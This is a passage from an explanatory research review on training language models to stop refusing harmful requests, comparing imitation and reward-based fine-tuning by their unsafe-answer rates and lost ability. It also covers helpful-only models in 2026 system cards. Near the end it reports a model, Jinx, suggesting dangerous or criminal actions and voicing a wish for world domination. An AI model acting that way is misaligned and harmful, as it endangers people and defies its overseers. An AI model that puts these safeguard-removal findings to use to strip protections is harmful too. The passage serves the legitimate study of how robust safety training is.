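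OpenAI has used the same approach on other models, including ChatGPT agent, and calls it highly effective. This makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, but these models share a developer and a training system.

### A direct comparison of rewards and imitation

Feng and colleagues used imitation and reward-based training to remove refusals from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same harmful requests and similar amounts of computing. For imitation, the researchers used the answers that came with the requests and tried three learning rates. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by a moderation model, and the average score on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH) and MMLU-Pro.

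| Model and measure | Original | Imitation, lowest rate | Imitation, middle rate | Imitation, highest rate | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, unsafe answers | 9.3 | 32.9 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ability | 63.8 | 59.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers | 5.8 | 30.0 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ability | 72.3 | 71.8 | 47.9 | 49.3 | 72.9 |
| Ministral 8B, unsafe answers | 20.1 | 69.0 | 64.9 | 70.9 | 83.7 |
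| Ministral 8B, ability | 55.9 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 35.6 | 56.3 |

Reward-based training produced the most unsafe answers in every model and changed average ability by less than two points. In the Qwen models, imitation training either left most refusals in place or lowered average ability by more than 20 points. These results make it harder to attribute OpenAI's finding entirely to a huge budget or a very capable starting model, since these tests had neither.

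Imitation did not always do much damage, though. At the lowest rate, Ministral gave unsafe answers to 69% of requests and lost less than two points of ability. For the Qwen models, the gap between the lowest and middle rates is wide, and a setting in between might have given a better trade-off. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each kind of fine-tuning, while Feng and colleagues tried three for imitation.

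Some of the damage also looks like a change in how the models answer. At the middle rate, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 89.4% to 33.2% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 70.4% to 61.0% on competition mathematics. Since the model could still solve most competition problems, it had more likely learned to answer simple questions too briefly, or in a form that the grading program couldn't read, than forgotten arithmetic.

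Feng and colleagues also compared answer quality, which few studies measure. They tested the models on questions about hazardous knowledge, reworded to make the intent openly malicious. The original models scored 15% to 16%. After imitation training they scored 12% to 52%, depending on the model and the learning rate, and after reward-based training they scored 50% to 65%. Because the original models often refused, these scores reflect both willingness and accuracy, so the gap between the two methods can't all be attributed to better answers.

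The experiment varied who wrote the answers as well as the training method. The imitation answers came from BeaverTails, the public dataset which Fang, Zhou and Chen suspected of containing low-quality examples when they tested replay. Only the reward-based runs penalized divergence from the original model. A harmfulness grader also supplied their rewards, so they trained the models on something close to what the safety test measured. On a second set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 45% after reward-based training and 44% after imitation at the highest rate.

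A further experiment could separate the effect of using rewards from the effect of where the training answers come from. Researchers would train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the reward-trained model's answers. If that copy kept its abilities, the source of the answers would matter more than the use of rewards, as it did in the digit experiments in *RL's Razor*. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison using LoRA. Imitation then did less damage but also removed fewer refusals, and reward-based training kept its advantage.

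Research on training models to refuse gives similar results. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training largely preserved reasoning models' scores on competition mathematics but noticeably lowered their scores on GPQA Diamond. Its effect on safety depended heavily on the dataset, and some datasets made models less safe. Reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better, without needing high-quality example answers.

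### Helpful-only models in 2026

Developers still make helpful-only models, but no system card from 2026 appears to compare one with the released version on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, comes close. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several training snapshots and a helpful-only version, but reported only the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model can do, but readers can't tell whether the helpful-only version did better or worse than the snapshots. Unless the card states otherwise, its remaining results are for the final model with safeguards.

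The card describes both versions in one evaluation, which tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only model fell well short of the ability needed to do so autonomously, and the released model refused. Because a refusal doesn't measure ability, this comparison can't reveal any damage either. Anthropic used a helpful-only model in the same evaluation for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

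Benchmark scores would not fully measure the helpfulness a model retains. A helpful-only model can keep its abilities but behave differently on harmless requests, so it could pass a science test and still give poor everyday advice. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five models without refusals, including helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It found some misalignment in the Sonnet 4 version and in a Qwen model altered by refusal ablation. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, was the most misaligned. Its answers to a standard set of eight questions sometimes suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination.
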